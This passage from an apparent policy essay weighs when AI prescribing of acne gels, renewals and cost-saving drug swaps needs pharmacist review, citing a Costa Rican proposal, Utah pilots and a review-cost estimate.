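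For acne gels and stable renewals, the access argument seems stronger, provided that the AI has the patient's record. The Costa Rican proposal is too broad here because it includes antimicrobials among the drugs that AI should not start independently. That covers clindamycin gel, although an acne gel carries little of the risk that leads hospitals to restrict antibiotics. The proposal's underlying principle, that review should increase with the severity of the possible harm and how hard it is to reverse, gives a more sensible answer.

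These lists may grow. Michelle Mello, who had called most of Doctronic's drugs low risk, warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone planned. Nolla is already exploring birth control and hopes to treat patients as young as 13, and Doctronic wants to add injectable diabetes drugs. Each addition makes interactions, monitoring and insurance coverage matter more.

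Swapping drugs to save money needs the stricter treatment. The patient already has a prescription her doctor thought right, and unless she can't afford it, the swap gives her no benefit that would justify a new risk. Pharmacist review would be cheap. In the Chinese outpatient study, pharmacists with a model's help took 1.12 minutes per prescription, so reviewing all 1,559 of EcoRxAgent's test prescriptions would take about 29 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, each review would cost $1.12, a small part of the $9 a month saved on the statin. Even if longer prescriptions took five times as long, one month's saving would cover the review.
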